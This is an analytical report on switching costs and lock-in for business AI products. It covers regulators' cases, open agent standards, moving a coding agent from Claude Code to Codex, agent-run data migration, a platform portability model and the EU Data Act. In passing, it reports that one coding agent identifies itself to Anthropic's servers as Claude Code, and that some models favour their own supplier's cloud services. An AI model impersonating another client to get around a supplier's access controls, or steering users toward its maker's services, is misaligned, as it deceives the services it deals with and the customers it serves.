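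The consultation has closed, and the CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). Even if it confirms the status, it would have to write the rules, so customers' choices would not change straight away.

The CMA is also investigating whether Microsoft misled subscribers when it added Copilot to Microsoft 365 plans and raised their prices in January 2025, as Corbeels (2026) reports in *CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Pricing Disclosure*. The case concerns what Microsoft told subscribers, so its outcome will provide little evidence of how hard it is for a business to leave.

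### What buyers say about leaving

Buyers' statements are the weakest evidence on lock-in, because people can express a worry without having to act on it and may answer differently depending on who asks. The CMA found that many cloud customers think the costs of switching or using several clouds outweigh the benefits. Customers could think so because the costs are high or because the benefits are small, and only high costs would suggest lock-in.

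Adshead (2026) reports in *The £1,100 lock-in* that a parish council was among those who responded to the Microsoft investigation, and that the responses also raised the issue of a £60 million public-sector bill. Such responses can reveal problems that a regulator hadn't thought of. But organisations with a complaint are more likely to respond, so the number of complaints doesn't show how common a problem is.

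In Menlo's 2024 report, as quoted by Willison, the reasons companies most often gave for moving to a new model were security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). Reducing dependence on a supplier wasn't among the top four. Some of these companies may have stayed with the same supplier, since the wording covers any new model. About eight months later, Menlo concluded that customers changed models for performance and not for price, which is hard to reconcile with price ranking second in the 2024 report.

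IT Brew's interviews describe these worries in more detail but don't measure how many buyers share them. Carlsson, the Gartner analyst, said some companies have thousands or tens of thousands of agents and that many IT staff are "just overwhelmed". They have no settled way to list the agents' components, let alone decide which supplier to move them to. He advised against signing any long-term AI contract while the market is changing so fast. Gartner sells advice on such decisions, so it has some interest in making them sound difficult.

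Some buyers worried about lock-in have made it easier to switch suppliers. JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees so that the bank could change the underlying models, and its chief data officer said it did not want "to be beholden to any one model provider", according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*. Morgan Stanley chose a close partnership with OpenAI instead. In a survey about lock-in, JPMorgan might well express more concern than Morgan Stanley, although it has done more to make leaving easy.

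## Import tools, open formats and AI-run migration

JPMorgan paid for its own portal so that it could change models easily. Smaller companies now get some of that freedom without building anything, because AI suppliers share several file formats, some products read or import a rival's data, and AI agents can do part of the work of moving. These developments are the main evidence that switching costs are falling. They are most advanced in coding agents, which programmers use to write and repair software, and less advanced in the office products that hold most of Tarn Freight's material.

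### What four open standards carry

MCP connects agents to tools and data. A2A lets agents from different suppliers find one another through a published description, the agent card, and then exchange tasks. AGENTS.md is a text file that gives coding agents instructions for a project, such as how to run its tests. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with small programs. Its main file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a description, so most agents load the rest only when they need it.

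| Standard | Who started it and who looks after it | What it carries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic; now the Linux Foundation | Connections to tools and data | Passwords, access rights, the agent's own instructions |
| A2A | Google; now the Linux Foundation | Tasks and replies between agents | Each agent's memory and inner workings |
| AGENTS.md | OpenAI and other makers of coding agents; now the Linux Foundation | Project instructions | Memory, past sessions, permissions |
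| Agent skills | Anthropic, as an open specification | Procedures and small programs | How well a given model follows them |

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts software projects shared by many companies. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, worry that standards which began inside one company could still fragment or lock customers in. A neutral host like this reduces that risk, but suppliers still choose which parts of a standard to support. For example, MCP also covers stored prompts and reference material, but *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) reports that most coding agents that use MCP leave these out.

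None of the four standards describes a whole agent. In *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, Cao, Chang and colleagues at Snap (2026) say that no widely adopted standard does, and they propose one. It puts an agent's instructions, permitted tools, memory settings, spending limit and output format in a single file, which separate software runs. In their example, a company that replaces Salesforce with HubSpot, a rival system for customer records, changes only the agent's MCP connection.

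That is probably too simple. Their sample file lists permitted tools by name, so the company would have to rewrite the list if HubSpot's tools had different names. It would also have to move the customer records. The file does make the agent's dependencies easy to find, and it names the model on one line that is quick to change, though the company would still need to test the new model.

### Moving a coding agent from Claude Code to Codex

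Suppose Tarn's programmers maintain the tracking program with Anthropic's Claude Code and want to move to Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of a March 2026 copy of Claude Code and a July version of Codex, so most of the move can be traced.

The project instructions are the easiest part to move. Claude Code reads them from a file called CLAUDE.md and Codex reads them from AGENTS.md, so Tarn copies the text into a file with the new name. Tarn can also copy its skills, such as one for updating customs forms, but an automatic trigger may stop working. Claude Code adds a feature to the shared format that can activate a skill when the agent opens certain files, so in Codex a programmer might have to call the skill by name.

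Both products support MCP, so Tarn doesn't need a new connector for its shipment database, but it must still register the connection in Codex and sign in again. A2A doesn't help with this move because neither product has it built in.

Tarn has also written a hook, a small program that runs at a set moment, to stop the agent from changing the live database. Codex copied Claude Code's names for these moments exactly, so the hook should need few changes. Permissions need more care because Codex uses the operating system to limit what an agent can reach, while Claude Code makes that protection optional and relies more on rules, an AI classifier and questions to the user. After a switch, a command that used to run freely may fail or, worse, one that used to be blocked may run.

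Codex can import old Claude Code sessions. It finds the conversations saved on the programmer's computer, converts them to its own format and keeps a list of what it has imported. It also offers to translate the settings file.

Some of the agent's behaviour comes from instructions that Tarn didn't write. OpenAI sends Codex different instructions for each model from its own servers, and can change them without updating the customer's software. Tarn could therefore copy every file correctly and still get different results from the same request.

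### What coding agents read from their rivals

Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven coding agents, about four million lines of code in all. For eight of them, they also compared the July versions with those of three months earlier. Four of the products read material made for a competitor:

| Product | What it reads or imports |
|---|---|
| Codex | Claude Code's saved sessions, settings and plugins |
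| OpenCode | Skills stored in Claude Code's folder |
| OpenHands | Claude Code's plugins, and instruction files written for other agents |
| Hermes | Instruction files written for other agents, including Claude Code and Cursor |

OpenHands can also run Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI, so a programmer can change agents and keep the same workspace. It does this through the Agent Client Protocol, a standard originally meant for connecting coding agents to text editors. No product in the study worked this way in April.

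Nine of the eleven products support Skills, and eight support MCP. Only Gemini CLI supports A2A, and Barbaste and colleagues consider large-scale demand for it unproven. That finding applies to coding tools, but in SAP's software, A2A is part of the preferred route for outside agents.

Codex's importer makes it easier to leave Claude Code, but not to leave Codex later. OpenAI has much less reason to build a tool that helps customers leave. A customer that uses the importer and then works in Codex for two years will have two years of sessions in OpenAI's format. Shared formats such as skills are better because the same folder can move in either direction.

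Customers can also avoid depending on one coding agent by putting a software layer above several of them. Omnigent, which the data company Databricks released as open-source software in June 2026, runs Claude Code, Codex and many others through one interface. Because Omnigent keeps the session record, a user can change agents in the middle of a session. Some features, such as a goal-setting mode for Codex, still work with only one agent. As with the Pentagon's Maven, the customer can more easily replace the parts inside but comes to depend on the outer layer. Unlike Maven's users, Omnigent's customers could keep running the software if its maker stopped supporting it.

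Barbaste and colleagues conclude that coding agents have turned from tools into platforms, with the kind of lock-in that operating systems have always had. They see the importers as a sign that suppliers now compete to hold users' data. They leave open whether a few platforms will dominate or agents will become interchangeable parts.

They read the code but did not run the products, so their evidence shows which import features exist but not how well they work. For example, a session might arrive in Codex with its text intact but its links to earlier files broken. They also warn that feature lists go out of date within weeks. Vendors can also replace open tools with closed ones. Google ended consumer service for the open-source Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026 and is replacing it with Antigravity CLI, whose code is closed.

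### Moving an office assistant's memory

Codex can import Claude Code's sessions without Anthropic's help because they are ordinary files on the programmer's computer. ChatGPT's histories and memories are on OpenAI's servers, so another company's import tool is limited to what the customer can get out.

For memory, there is a simple workaround. A user asks the old assistant to list everything it remembers about them, then pastes the list into the new one. If each of Tarn's 500 employees spent 15 minutes on this, it would cost

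500 × 0.25 × $50 = $6,250

which is small next to the $50,000 Tarn expects to spend on retraining. But the list may be incomplete, and it may contain details about customers that Tarn's security staff would not want 500 people copying by hand.

Full chat histories are harder for a business to move than for an individual. An importer that requires ChatGPT's export file is of little use to employees whose plan doesn't let them download one. If an administrator exports the histories instead, someone would probably have to split them up by employee before importing them.

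### Agents that do the moving

The more ambitious argument is that AI will make migration cheap even where suppliers offer no help. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* observes that companies mostly stay with their accounting, payroll and customer systems because leaving takes a lot of work. Someone has to move the old data, restore the settings and notify everyone who deals with the company. These jobs are complicated, but they have clear tests of success, such as whether a payment went through. An AI agent can therefore do them, check the results, and run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable.

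The paper expects this to remove the part of lock-in that comes only from the work of switching. In its payroll example, changing supplier will become mechanically easy, but the old supplier would keep some advantage from its record of correct tax filings and its ability to fix errors, because payroll mistakes are expensive.

Marro and Torr argue that suppliers can't prevent the change. Agents can translate one program's data format into another's, which used to require custom code. They can also use a website as a person does, by clicking buttons and filling in forms. A supplier that closes its API therefore can't keep agents out of its website without shutting out its customers too. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the best agent's success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people.

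The benchmark supports the claim that agents can use software made for people, but it is less informative about migration, where a company needs nearly every record to be right. If Tarn had 200 settings to recreate and an agent succeeded at the WebArena rate, the agent would fail on about 57 of them. Newer agents would do better, and a person would also fail on some. But Tarn would have to find the failures, which may be harder than fixing them.

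Marro and Torr themselves warn that an agent can match the wrong fields or leave one out, corrupting data without any error message. If "delivery date" means the promised date in Tarn's old system and the actual date in its new one, an agent might copy the promised dates across as actual ones. Every late pallet would then appear to have arrived on time. Counting the records wouldn't reveal the error, since none would be missing.

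People therefore still have to check the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that the cost of doing a task will fall much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification takes human time. Migration is one of the easier tasks to verify, since a company can compare the new system's output with the old one's.

Neither paper supports its case for cheap migration with the time or cost of an actual move. The closest measurement so far is Amazon's estimate of the labour software saves in adapting prompts, which is only one part of switching models.

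Tarn's own figures show how much an agent could save. Of its $180,000 switching cost, $70,000 is for rebuilding. Suppose an agent does that work for $2,000 in model charges, and engineers spend 150 hours checking it at $100 an hour. Rebuilding then costs $17,000, and the total becomes

$180,000 − $70,000 + $17,000 = $127,000

The premium Tarn's supplier can charge before leaving would save Tarn money falls from $10 to about $7 per seat per month. If the move also takes one month instead of two, Tarn saves another $20,000 on running both systems, and the premium falls to about $6. But even if rebuilding were free and instant, Tarn would still have to retrain 500 people and risk a botched changeover, and agents can do less to reduce either.

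### An agent can convert only what it may read

The larger objection is that an agent can only convert what it can read. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* accepts this, and its prediction excludes context that a customer can't export. For Tarn, that includes the weights of its tuned model and the rules its old assistant used to choose memories. For these, an agent can only observe what the old product does and try to imitate it.

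An agent may not be allowed to read everything it is technically able to read. Marro and Torr point out that many websites' terms ban automated access and that enforcement has been inconsistent. Suppliers can also use technology to obstruct agents. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, sends suspected AI crawlers through a maze of meaningless pages to waste their resources.

A business is more exposed to these measures than an individual. Someone who uses an agent to copy their own posts from a social network risks losing one account. If Tarn used an unauthorised agent to extract its records from SAP, SAP could suspend Tarn's API access just when Tarn needed the old system to keep working. As Marro and Torr say, closing an API may not keep agents out, but a contract can still deter a careful company from using one.

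According to Barbaste and colleagues, the coding agent Pi identifies itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code so that people can use a Claude subscription in it. Users avoid paying separately for the model, but Anthropic could presumably block the arrangement at any time.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies the legal question behind these disputes as whether the law treats a customer's agent as the customer or as automation. An agent that logs in and clicks through pages looks much the same to a supplier as unwanted automated traffic. If the agent counts as the customer, the customer's right to its data extends to the agent, and switching costs fall sharply. Otherwise, suppliers can refuse the agent on security grounds.

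Even agents with full access could create a new dependence. Marro and Torr warn that companies might escape lock-in to individual applications but become locked in to the supplier of the agent that connects them. Some models' bias toward their own supplier's cloud services suggests that this concern is reasonable. Marro and Torr still think the benefits are worth the risks, and they recommend open-source agents and clear records of why an agent chose one service over another.

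### Why a supplier might make leaving easier

Most reductions in switching costs so far have come from customers and rivals. Xie asks when an AI platform would choose to reduce its own. The model covers outside developers who build agents on a platform. It starts from their fear of being held up, meaning that the platform will change the terms after they have spent their money.

Suppose a developer could build an AI customs agent for $60,000. The agent would earn $100,000 on one platform but only $20,000 anywhere else, because its test records and customer permissions can't move. Once the agent is built, the platform can raise its fees until the developer keeps barely more than $20,000. The developer foresees this and doesn't build the agent, so the platform earns nothing from it.

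Now suppose the platform lets developers take those records with them, and the agent could earn $70,000 elsewhere. The platform has to let the developer keep at least that much, which covers the $60,000 cost. The developer therefore builds the agent, which it would not have done if the records had to stay behind, and the platform can collect up to $30,000.

In Xie's model, developers choose how much to invest. Each unit of investment, e, would earn a return r outside the platform, and the cost of investing is c × e² / 2. Because the platform can take everything above the outside return, a developer maximises r × e − c × e² / 2 and so invests

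e = r / c

Greater portability, p, raises r and therefore investment. Without it, developers invest too little because they expect to lose part of what their own agents earn and because they ignore the benefit to others. For example, a payment agent makes a booking agent more useful because together they can complete a purchase.

Granting a little portability raises the platform's profit if

N × Δ × e′ > N × r′ × e + C′ + T′ + (1 − v) × H′

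N is the number of developers, and Δ is the value of an extra unit of investment above what the developer could earn elsewhere. A prime marks how fast a quantity rises as portability increases. The left side is the value of the new investment. The first term on the right is the extra money the platform must leave with developers on what they would have built anyway. The other terms are the cost of exporting records (C), business lost to rivals (T), and harm from false or outdated records (H). This harm shrinks as the evidence behind the records becomes more reliable (v).

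Xie illustrates the model with six developers, c = 4, and an outside return of 0.8 without portability, so each developer invests 0.2 units. With Xie's other values, the left side of the condition is about 12.5 and the right side is 2.4, so the platform gains by opening up a little. As it opens further, the benefit shrinks and the costs grow. With fairly reliable records (v = 0.75), profit peaks at a portability of 0.42 on a scale from zero to one, which roughly doubles each developer's investment to 0.41 units. The best level for society is higher, because the platform counts money that goes to developers and rivals as a loss. Xie notes that society's best level can instead be lower than the platform's if moving causes enough duplicated work or security problems.

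These numbers are invented. The model assumes that the platform can't make binding promises about future fees, while the destination can promise in advance to accept imported records. It leaves out price competition between similar platforms and the temptation for a platform to favour its own agents. Portability still encourages investment if developers have some bargaining power, as long as the platform has some too. The effect is smaller if developers already work on several platforms, because they have less to lose.

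Xie's argument is weaker for a customer like Tarn. Tarn may also build fewer agents if it fears later price rises, which gives its supplier one reason to offer portability. But Tarn's agents work only on its own freight, so they don't make the platform more useful to anyone else. A supplier that followed Xie's reasoning would offer better exit terms to the developer of a widely used payment agent than to Tarn.

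Portability lets a developer move to a competitor if a platform raises its fees. It also leaves the platform free to change those fees when its costs rise, which a promise not to raise them would not.

Portability has value only if another platform accepts the transferred data. A record of 98% success means little if the agent earned it with an older model or on easier tasks, so Xie suggests that records state the task, the agent's version, how it was tested and the date. Both platforms have to pay to set up such an exchange, and neither gains unless the other also pays, so each may wait for the other even when both would profit. OpenAI avoided this problem with Codex's importer because the sessions were already on users' computers, so it could build both sides of the exchange itself.

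## The European Union's Data Act

Suppliers have little reason to build good export tools for customers who want to leave. The European Union's Data Act requires them to do part of that work. Since 12 September 2025, it has given customers of cloud services the right to leave on fixed terms and take their data with them. The switching rules are in Articles 23 to 31 and 34 of the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023). According to its preamble, legislators acted because few suppliers had adopted voluntary codes of conduct. The rules bind any supplier with customers in the EU, wherever the supplier is based, and cover both free and paid versions. Suppose Tarn Freight is a Belgian company.

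### Whether the Act covers AI software

The Act regulates "data processing services", which give a customer on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink with need. An API for an AI model clearly fits this definition. Tarn's programs can send text at any time, the supplier's shared machines process it, and the bill rises with use. It is less clear whether the definition covers an assistant that Tarn rents by the seat.

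Heuking (2026), a German law firm, gives the example of an online accounting program. The program uses scalable computers in the background, but its customers buy it as a business tool and configure payroll rules rather than servers. Lawyers disagree about whether the background computing is enough to bring such a program under the Data Act.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in *data processing service* that the definition was designed to cover software as a service (finished programs rented online). The Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), seems to take a narrower view. Its draft guidance of 19 October 2026 reads the Act as covering only customers who use a service specifically for its access to shared computing capacity, according to *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026). However, the same draft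 recommends a broad reading where one part of the definition is in doubt.

The text supports the German view. The preamble lists software as a service as one of three standard kinds of data processing service, and includes applications among the "computing resources" that customers share. So a company that rents an application is using a computing resource. But a preamble guides courts and does not bind them, so a supplier of AI assistants could still contest the point. The rest of this account assumes that the Act covers Tarn's platform.

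Some duties apply only when the old and new services are of the "same service type", meaning they share a main purpose, a service model and main functions. The German regulator commissioned WIK's *Classification of Data Processing Services for the Purposes of Switching Providers*, which developed a method for sorting services by type. Two office assistants would presumably be the same type. If Tarn instead rented a bare model and wrote its own program around it, the new service might be a different type. Tarn could still leave and take its data, but it would have a weaker claim to a particular export format.

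### An exit, step by step

Suppose Tarn tells its supplier on 1 February 2027 that it is moving to a rival.

| Step | Limit in the Act | Latest or earliest end for Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Two months at most | 1 April at the latest |
| Transition | 30 calendar days at most | 1 May at the latest |
| Time to retrieve data | 30 calendar days at least | 31 May at the earliest |

During the transition, the supplier has to keep the service running securely, give reasonable help, and warn Tarn of known risks to continuity. Tarn has to keep paying, which at $40 a seat comes to $60,000 for three months of notice and transition, though it can use the old assistant throughout. Once the retrieval period is over and the move has succeeded, the supplier must erase Tarn's data.

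If the supplier considers 30 days technically unfeasible, it has 14 working days from Tarn's request, until 19 February, to say so and justify a longer transition of up to seven months. A seven-month transition would end on 1 November, and retrieval would end on 1 December or later. The supplier has to prove that it needs the time. Tarn can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate, which helps a customer with 500 people to retrain.

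These periods start when a customer decides to leave. The company that lost its help bot's instructions when OpenAI closed the Assistants API had not decided to leave, so the Act might not have given it 30 days to recover them. The switching rules also exclude test versions that a supplier offers for a limited time. OpenAI called the Assistants API a beta, but would find it hard to claim that exclusion because companies ran live services on it.

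### Charges that end and charges that remain

Until 12 January 2027, a supplier may charge a customer for switching, but only enough to cover its direct costs of the switch. From that date, it may not charge for the work the Act requires, including transferring data out of its cloud, known as egress (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). Tarn would save the $4,000 it would otherwise pay to move 50,000 gigabytes out of its cloud.

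Hale (2026) points out in *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* that ordinary leaving costs remain. Tarn pays its normal bill until the contract ends, and the supplier can charge for extra help if Tarn asks for it and agrees the price first. A customer that keeps two clouds may also have to pay to move data between them after January, but no more than the transfers cost the supplier. Legislators allowed this charge because such transfers can go on indefinitely, while a departing customer takes its data out once. Microsoft and AWS have since agreed to similar terms in Britain, where the Act does not apply.

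Early-termination fees are a larger gap. The Act leaves them out of its definition of switching charges, and its preamble accepts "proportionate" penalties in fixed-term contracts without giving a figure. Suppose Tarn leaves a three-year contract after two years. The remaining fees come to

500 × $40 × 12 = $240,000

and a penalty of that size would make the right to leave nearly worthless. A penalty of a quarter would be $60,000. The supplier could most easily defend taking back a discount. If Tarn had been paying $4 less per seat each month because it committed to three years, the discount so far would be $48,000. Suppliers have to disclose possible penalties before the customer signs, but one that loses its egress fees in January could still try to recover the money through penalties, and customers would have to argue about what is proportionate.

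The Act also requires suppliers to rewrite their contracts to set out the notice period, the transition and a full list of what the customer can take. According to Rijo, the ACM expects old contracts to comply as well as new ones. The ACM's draft includes a 28-question checklist. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* offers optional standard clauses for cloud contracts. The law firm Taylor Wessing complained that these clauses were still drafts after the Commission's deadline for adopting them, and that exactly how suppliers must carry out an exit remained "frustratingly unclear".

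### What Tarn may take with it

A departing customer can take its exportable data and its digital assets. Exportable data are the input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service generates directly, indirectly or jointly with the supplier. They exclude anything that is a trade secret or protected intellectual property of the supplier or another company. Digital assets are things in digital form that the customer has a right to use regardless of its contract with the old supplier, such as a program licensed from someone else.

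The Act does not mention embeddings, AI memory or model weights, so the answers for those have to come from the definitions:

| Item | Can Tarn take it? | Settled or open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and tuning examples it uploaded | Yes | Settled |
| Chat histories | Yes | Settled |
| Instructions it wrote for its agents | Yes | Settled |
| Instructions the supplier added | Probably not | Open |
| Stored memories | Probably | Open |
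| Embeddings in the supplier's index | Perhaps | Open |
| Tuned weights of a closed model | Probably not | Open |
| Tuned weights of an open-weight model | Probably | Open |

Uploaded documents are clearly input data. OpenAI's refusal to let customers download files they had uploaded for assistants or fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with that, unless it returns the files another way when a customer leaves. The preamble also includes settings and access rights among digital assets, which could spare Tarn some of the work of restoring the rules on who may see which file.

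Chat histories contain both input and output. The customer, meaning the company that signed the contract, has the right to them, so a supplier can deny individual employees an export as long as the company gets one. Data protection law still applies to any personal data in the histories.

An agent's instructions also count as input, because Tarn typed them. The software that runs the agent, and anything the supplier added out of Tarn's view, may be the supplier's trade secrets. Tarn could therefore receive a complete description of its pricing agent and still have to rebuild it.

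Whether memories are exportable depends on whether they count as data "indirectly" generated by the customer's use of the product. Suppose the assistant has recorded that a customer in Ghent prefers morning deliveries. Nobody at Tarn wrote that sentence, but it came from Tarn's use of the product. A supplier might cite a passage in the preamble that leaves out information "inferred or derived" by proprietary algorithms, but that passage concerns data from connected products such as vehicles and farm machinery, and the definition of exportable data does not repeat it. Tarn has the better argument for the text of the memories, but almost no claim to the assistant's method for choosing when to recall them.

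It is less clear whether the supplier must export embeddings. They come from Tarn's documents, but the supplier's model calculates them for use in the supplier's own index. A supplier may exempt categories of data specific to its service's internal workings if exporting them could expose trade secrets, provided that the exemption doesn't impede or delay the switch. The supplier could argue that a rival might use millions of passages and their embeddings to train an imitation of its embedding model. Tarn could answer that it already receives embeddings whenever it pays for an embedding API. Tarn has little reason to dispute the exemption, however, because embedding its whole archive again would cost about $400 in the earlier example.

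Tuned weights are worth more. Tarn and its supplier generated them jointly, which meets one of the tests in the definition. But the full weights of a closed model include the supplier's main product, so the exclusion for trade secrets seems to cover them. Tarn could ask for only the adapter, the small file of changes that LoRA produces. The supplier might object that even this reveals how its model is built, and Tarn couldn't use the adapter without the base model. With an open-weight model, the supplier has much less to protect, and Tarn can run the base model elsewhere under its public licence.

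### Stronger duties for servers than for software

If Tarn also rents plain servers to run its tracking program, it has a stronger right. The supplier of this basic infrastructure must take all reasonable measures to help Tarn achieve "functional equivalence" with a new supplier of the same service type, meaning that the new servers should give a materially comparable result from the same input for features both suppliers offer. The old supplier has to provide documentation, technical support and, where appropriate, tools, but it does not have to rebuild anything in its rival's data centre.

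Suppliers of finished software have lighter duties. They must provide open interfaces free of charge and, on request, export the data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format. They will also have to make their products compatible with certain European standards, but no sooner than 12 months after the Commission lists those standards in a central repository. WIK's *Data Act and the interoperability of data processing services* describes a study to help the Commission set up the repository and find candidate standards.

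The Act does not require anyone to ensure that a new assistant answers as the old one did. A supplier could hardly promise that, because models respond so differently to the same prompt. A company that runs an open-weight model on rented servers is in a better position, because the Act's stronger right covers the servers and the company supplies the model itself.

The lightest rules apply to custom-built services. If a supplier has built most of a service's main features for one customer and does not sell the service widely, it can keep charging for switching and need not ensure functional equivalence or compatibility with the listed standards. It must still let the customer leave and export its data, and must tell the customer before the contract is signed which duties don't apply. Tarn's 30 agents would not make the platform they run on custom-built, because the supplier sells the same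 platform to everyone.

### Staying with one supplier and using another

Article 34 also applies many of the duties when a customer uses two services side by side. Tarn may find this more useful than the right to leave, because the rules that Slack and SAP introduced mainly affect customers who stay. The preamble describes parallel use as combining services with complementary functions, and an outside search tool connected to Slack fits that description well.

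Tarn could argue that Slack's ban on lasting indexes is one of the contractual obstacles the Act requires suppliers to remove. Slack could reply that its live search is already an open interface, and that the Act does not entitle a search company to keep a second copy of every message. The Act is unclear on this point. Its right to export data also applies to parallel use, which supports Tarn, but a right to receive data in a usable format does not clearly include a continuous feed.

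The Act gives less help against SAP's agent rules. Its rules on data processing services do not cover companies that run SAP's software on their own servers. For SAP's cloud customers, the duty to provide open interfaces might require some access for outside agents, though SAP would say its endorsed routes provide it. The limit on charges for parallel use covers the cost of transferring data, and SAP could describe a fee for running an agent or a gateway as payment for a separate service.

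### The proposed changes

In November 2025, two months after the switching rules took effect, the Commission proposed relaxing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks up the Act with the new wording. For contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025, the proposal would exempt suppliers from most of the switching duties, but not from the ban on switching charges, if they have adapted most of the service to the customer or are small or mid-sized companies. Basic infrastructure would stay under the full rules.

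There is a fair case for this, because a small software firm that priced a five-year contract before the rules applied did not allow for the customer leaving on two months' notice. But customers with old contracts have had the longest time to build up material they can't easily move. Tarn's contract, signed in late 2024, is old enough, but Tarn would probably keep its full rights because it bought a standard platform from a large supplier.

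None of this is law yet. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and any line can still change until the two agree (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The ban on switching charges will therefore begin before Parliament has taken a position.

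### Enforcement and early experience

National regulators enforce the Act, investigate complaints and can impose fines. The responsible regulator is normally in the country where the supplier has its main EU establishment. If Tarn's supplier runs its European business from Ireland, a Belgian complaint could end up with an Irish authority. In the Netherlands, Houthoff's *ACM and AP now authorised to enforce Data Act* reports that the ACM and the data protection authority can now enforce the Act. The ACM's draft guidance doesn't show whom it might pursue. The examples are fictional, and the ACM says they don't indicate its priorities.

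ACM's *Data Act Cloud* (2026) reports how switching went before the Act, based on a survey of 420 business users of cloud services between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 172 that had tried to switch, 52 (30%) failed. Among those that succeeded, about three in five found it easy to take their data along, but about half said the move had slowed or disrupted their business, and 53% said the old supplier had made leaving difficult. Around 40% had paid the old supplier to leave.

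The Act directly addresses the problems in the last two findings. The disruption is harder for a law to prevent, and the survey suggests that extracting data was often not the main difficulty. Nearly half of the respondents worked at firms with fewer than ten employees, and only ten respondents worked at firms with more than 250. 61% said they used Google, whose worldwide market share the ACM puts at 5%, so some may have been thinking of email or file storage. A company with Tarn's indexes and agents would probably have found switching harder.

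A right to complain is also only effective if customers use it. In the same survey, 44% had never heard of the Data Act. Only 13 of the 52 that failed to switch did anything about it, and the rest most often said acting was too much effort, too difficult or less urgent than other work.

An ACM study, reported in October 2026 by Analist.nl's *ACM*, found that Dutch energy suppliers want to depend less on the dominant cloud providers but rarely switch, because they fear high costs and disruption. Suppliers that did switch were satisfied. The others may be too pessimistic, or those that switched may have had the least to move.

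### Objections from both sides

Customers' main complaint is that the Act lets them take their data out but doesn't make it usable elsewhere. Jensen (2026), in *Det hjelper lite å bytte skyleverandør hvis dataene blir igjen*, argues that ending fees is not enough without common standards that make the data usable at the new supplier. Jensen works for Norway's standards body, which has an interest in that conclusion, but Forum Standaardisatie, in the Dutch study *Onderzoek cloud portabiliteit uitdagingen ontwikkelingen en standaarden* (2026), also found switching complex, expensive and often barely feasible. The Act's planned list of standards is meant to address this, and it may work for customer records, whose fields change slowly. AI products change faster, so a standard for agent memory could be out of date before the 12 months have passed.

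Suppliers can reasonably complain about uncertainty, since regulators still disagree about which software the Act covers. They can also argue that making it easier to leave will end early discounts and so save customers nothing overall. The simple two-period model supports this argument, but the argument is weaker when the cost of leaving grows after the customer signs, as Tarn's did.

Both sides may be overestimating the effect on a company like Tarn. Suppose the supplier's help and a complete export of settings save 100 of the 700 hours of rebuilding, which is worth $10,000, and halve the risk of a botched changeover, which is worth another $10,000. Tarn's switching cost falls from $180,000 to $160,000, and the premium its supplier can charge falls from $10 to about $9 per seat per month. The costs of retraining staff ($50,000) and running two systems for two months stay the same.
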